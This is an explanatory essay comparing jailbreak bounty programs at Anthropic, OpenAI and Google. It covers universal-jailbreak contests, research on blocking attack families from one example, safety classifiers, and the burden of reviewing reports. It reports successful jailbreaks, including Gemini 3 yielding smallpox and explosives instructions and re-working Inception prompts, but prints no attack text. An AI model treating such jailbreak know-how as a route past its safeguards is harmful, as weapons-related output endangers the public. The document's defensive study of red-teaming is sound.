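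### Jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered money for universal jailbreaks, mostly ones that extract information about biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

| Program | System tested | Forbidden questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Updated safeguard on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 |
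| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Safeguards on its current models | Fixed set on biology | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Five on biology | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

In the 2024 program, Anthropic gave participants access to an undeployed prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Participants could use any technique, but Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak.

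A larger challenge in early 2025 did produce a universal jailbreak. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, reports in its case study *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the guarded model. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. Google paid about seven times that $55,000 at its Tokyo event that April.

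Anthropic raised its maximum reward to $25,000 in May 2025 for a test of updated classifiers that stayed open for only about a week. It also opened a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks of its released models. On the form, it promised to reply within seven days to anyone whose submission worked, but did not explicitly offer money.

OpenAI's programs began on similar terms. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered one product and invited applications from people with experience in security, AI testing or biological and chemical risk. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved the full reward for the first person to clear all five questions with one prompt, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward. Researchers can now apply at any time, but OpenAI still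 chooses whom to admit and requires a non-disclosure agreement.

Google's defenders could reply that these are contests, with set questions, selected participants and often a closing date, so they don't show that an open-ended bounty for jailbreaks would work. The description is largely accurate, since both companies still set the questions and select the participants, though OpenAI has dropped the closing date.

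The set questions, though, avoid much of Google's difficulty. A prompt passes only if it gets detailed answers to the whole list, so no panel has to decide how bad an arbitrary piece of text is. The company can pay when someone passes, however long the retraining takes. But the set questions cover fewer kinds of jailbreak, and one that produces working malware earns nothing in a biology challenge. Anthropic has moved to fill that gap. Quartz (2026) reported that the company would start a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from its Fable 5 model.

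Like Google, OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks from its public bounty, but it runs a separate program for a small and dangerous class of them. Google has no known equivalent, and there is no public record of it paying for a jailbreak as such under any of its programs. The closest case is its reward to Carta's team, which was for leaking email rather than for getting past Bard's refusal.

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that Google should probably pay for jailbreaks that involve dangerous information. Its author also thinks the rival programs are too restrictive, and objects to the rule in OpenAI's public bounty that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. But the author admits that safety bounties might make a negligible difference overall, and asks the companies to measure the bounties' effect.

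### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

The value of a single report depends partly on what a company can do with it. If engineers need hundreds of examples to fix anything, Google is right to collect feedback in bulk. But if one example is enough to block a whole family of attacks, that report is immediately valuable.

Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). Their benchmark gives a defense a few examples of each jailbreak strategy, lets it adapt, and then measures how often further attacks succeed. All five defenses they tried relied on "proliferation", in which a language model writes many variants of an observed jailbreak. The most effective one used these variants to train a classifier that screens incoming prompts.

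After seeing just one example of each strategy, that classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of variants that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15. This is good evidence that one well-documented report can be enough to act on. It is weaker evidence about new strategies, because the defense can adapt only to attacks that somebody has noticed, and a bounty is one way to get people to report those.

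Later work on deployed models supports a similar conclusion. Anthropic found that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on written rules about allowed and forbidden content, so they didn't depend on a report of each attack. Even so, they missed a universal jailbreak found in the 2025 challenge.

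A case from 2026 is closer to the Rapid Response experiment. A jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. By the time the models returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). So a company under enough pressure can produce a fix for one technique without waiting for a general solution.

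It is less clear whether such fixes last. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a complaint from a security researcher who had worked with the computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University and found seven ways to jailbreak large language models. Two of them worked on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic marked his reports as resolved, but when he later retried one technique, Inception, the same prompts worked again. He says that even a basic blocklist would have caught them. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether the original fix failed or was missing from a later model.

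In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that cannot be recognized by any filter much faster than the model itself.

Google is right that jailbreaks need long-term work, since somebody has to keep testing old techniques on new models and looking for attacks that the filters miss. But Google could still pay for the report that starts that work. In ordinary software, too, an old flaw can return in a later version, and companies still pay the person who found it first.

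### What in-product feedback adds

Google's other argument, made by Kotsovinos and Flynn, is that in-product feedback captures "the necessary detailed metadata — like user context and model version" for safety teams to diagnose a model's behavior. A jailbreak that works in one version may fail in the next, and earlier turns of a conversation can change how a model responds to the last one. A screenshot sent to a bounty panel could leave out much of this information.

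One objection is that a bounty form could ask for the same information. Researchers who report software flaws routinely state which version they tested and what steps they followed, and the rules of OpenAI's biology bounty specify the model and the starting conditions. A researcher could also supply the full conversation.

Google can fairly answer that users don't see everything that affects a response. The model name on the screen may not identify the exact version running on the server, and the assistant may have drawn on saved information or files the user has forgotten. Automatic capture is probably more complete and reliable than a form. This is a reason to collect the data through the product, but it has no bearing on whether Google should pay the finder. Google could let researchers submit the conversation through the feedback function and cite that submission in a reward claim.

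The feedback function currently offers researchers less than a bounty does. Google asked them to keep reporting jailbreaks, in a line that TechRadar quoted from the launch post: "but please report via in-product feedback, and not through the VRP". The request included no promise of payment or public credit. A researcher who spends a week developing a universal jailbreak uses the same channel as a user who dislikes the tone of an answer.

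Critics might expect this to push researchers toward publishing their jailbreaks instead, and there is some anecdotal support. *Critical Security Vulnerability in Gemini Models Allowing Complete Bypass of Restrictions*, a post on Google's cloud forum, is about a jailbreak that the writer had first reported through the company's bug-reporting site. Google replied that the jailbreak might be outside the Abuse VRP and recommended product feedback. The writer sent a detailed report that way, heard nothing, and then posted publicly to get the security team's attention, leaving out the details of the method. The writer didn't ask for money, only for a reply and a secure way to reach the Gemini team, which Google could provide without paying anyone.

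A more prominent case is harder to interpret. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025) reported that researchers in South Korea got past Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards in five minutes and obtained instructions for making the smallpox virus and explosives. There is no indication that the lack of a reward led them to the press. A security team may want publicity for its own sake, and according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, many people share jailbreaks on social media for entertainment.

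Anthropic's experience also suggests that a bounty doesn't keep jailbreaks private. In June 2026 the company disputed a jailbreak of Fable 5 that a researcher had posted publicly, and the researcher behind the Inception complaint says he went public because nobody at Anthropic answered him. Nobody appears to have compared how often people publish jailbreaks of models with and without a bounty, so the claim that Google's policy drives researchers to publish is plausible but unproven. The two complaints about silence suggest that a prompt reply might matter as much as a reward.

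### The cost of reviewing reports

The work of reviewing submissions may be the best practical argument for excluding jailbreaks, though it is not one of Google's two stated reasons. Google's open-source bounty shows what can happen when reports become easy to produce. In October 2026, the company stopped accepting product vulnerabilities there after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports* said that Google would use the pause to rethink its process. Keverenge pointed out that Google had spent much of the year promoting AI as a way to find bugs.

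An open bounty for jailbreaks could attract even more reports. Making a false report about a software library look credible takes some technical knowledge, but anyone can ask a chatbot to write thousands of candidate jailbreaks. Reviewers would have to run each one several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They would then need an expert to judge whether the answer was accurate and dangerous.

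Anthropic's dispute over Fable 5 gives an idea of that work. Kovacs, a SecurityWeek editor, wrote that after one researcher's claim, the company examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content.

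Still, the pause concerned flaws in code, and it doesn't show how many jailbreak reports a bounty would attract. Google had also excluded jailbreaks three years before the pause. The company turned reports away without deciding that flaws in open-source code were no longer security issues. High volume is a good reason to make a program selective, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with applications and fixed questions. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests using a language model to grade submissions, which would be easier with a fixed list of questions than with open-ended submissions.

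Google's staff seem to care about keeping reports manageable. Two employees, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, wrote in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster abstract for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, that running the program had taught them how to give product teams "actionable information" while keeping a healthy community of researchers. A stream of unranked jailbreaks would make both harder.

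After the export controls, Anthropic said it was working with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It published an early draft when Fable 5 returned. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what a user can do, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could weaponize it, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. Google could use these scores to set a minimum severity for rewards, but it has announced no plan to do so.
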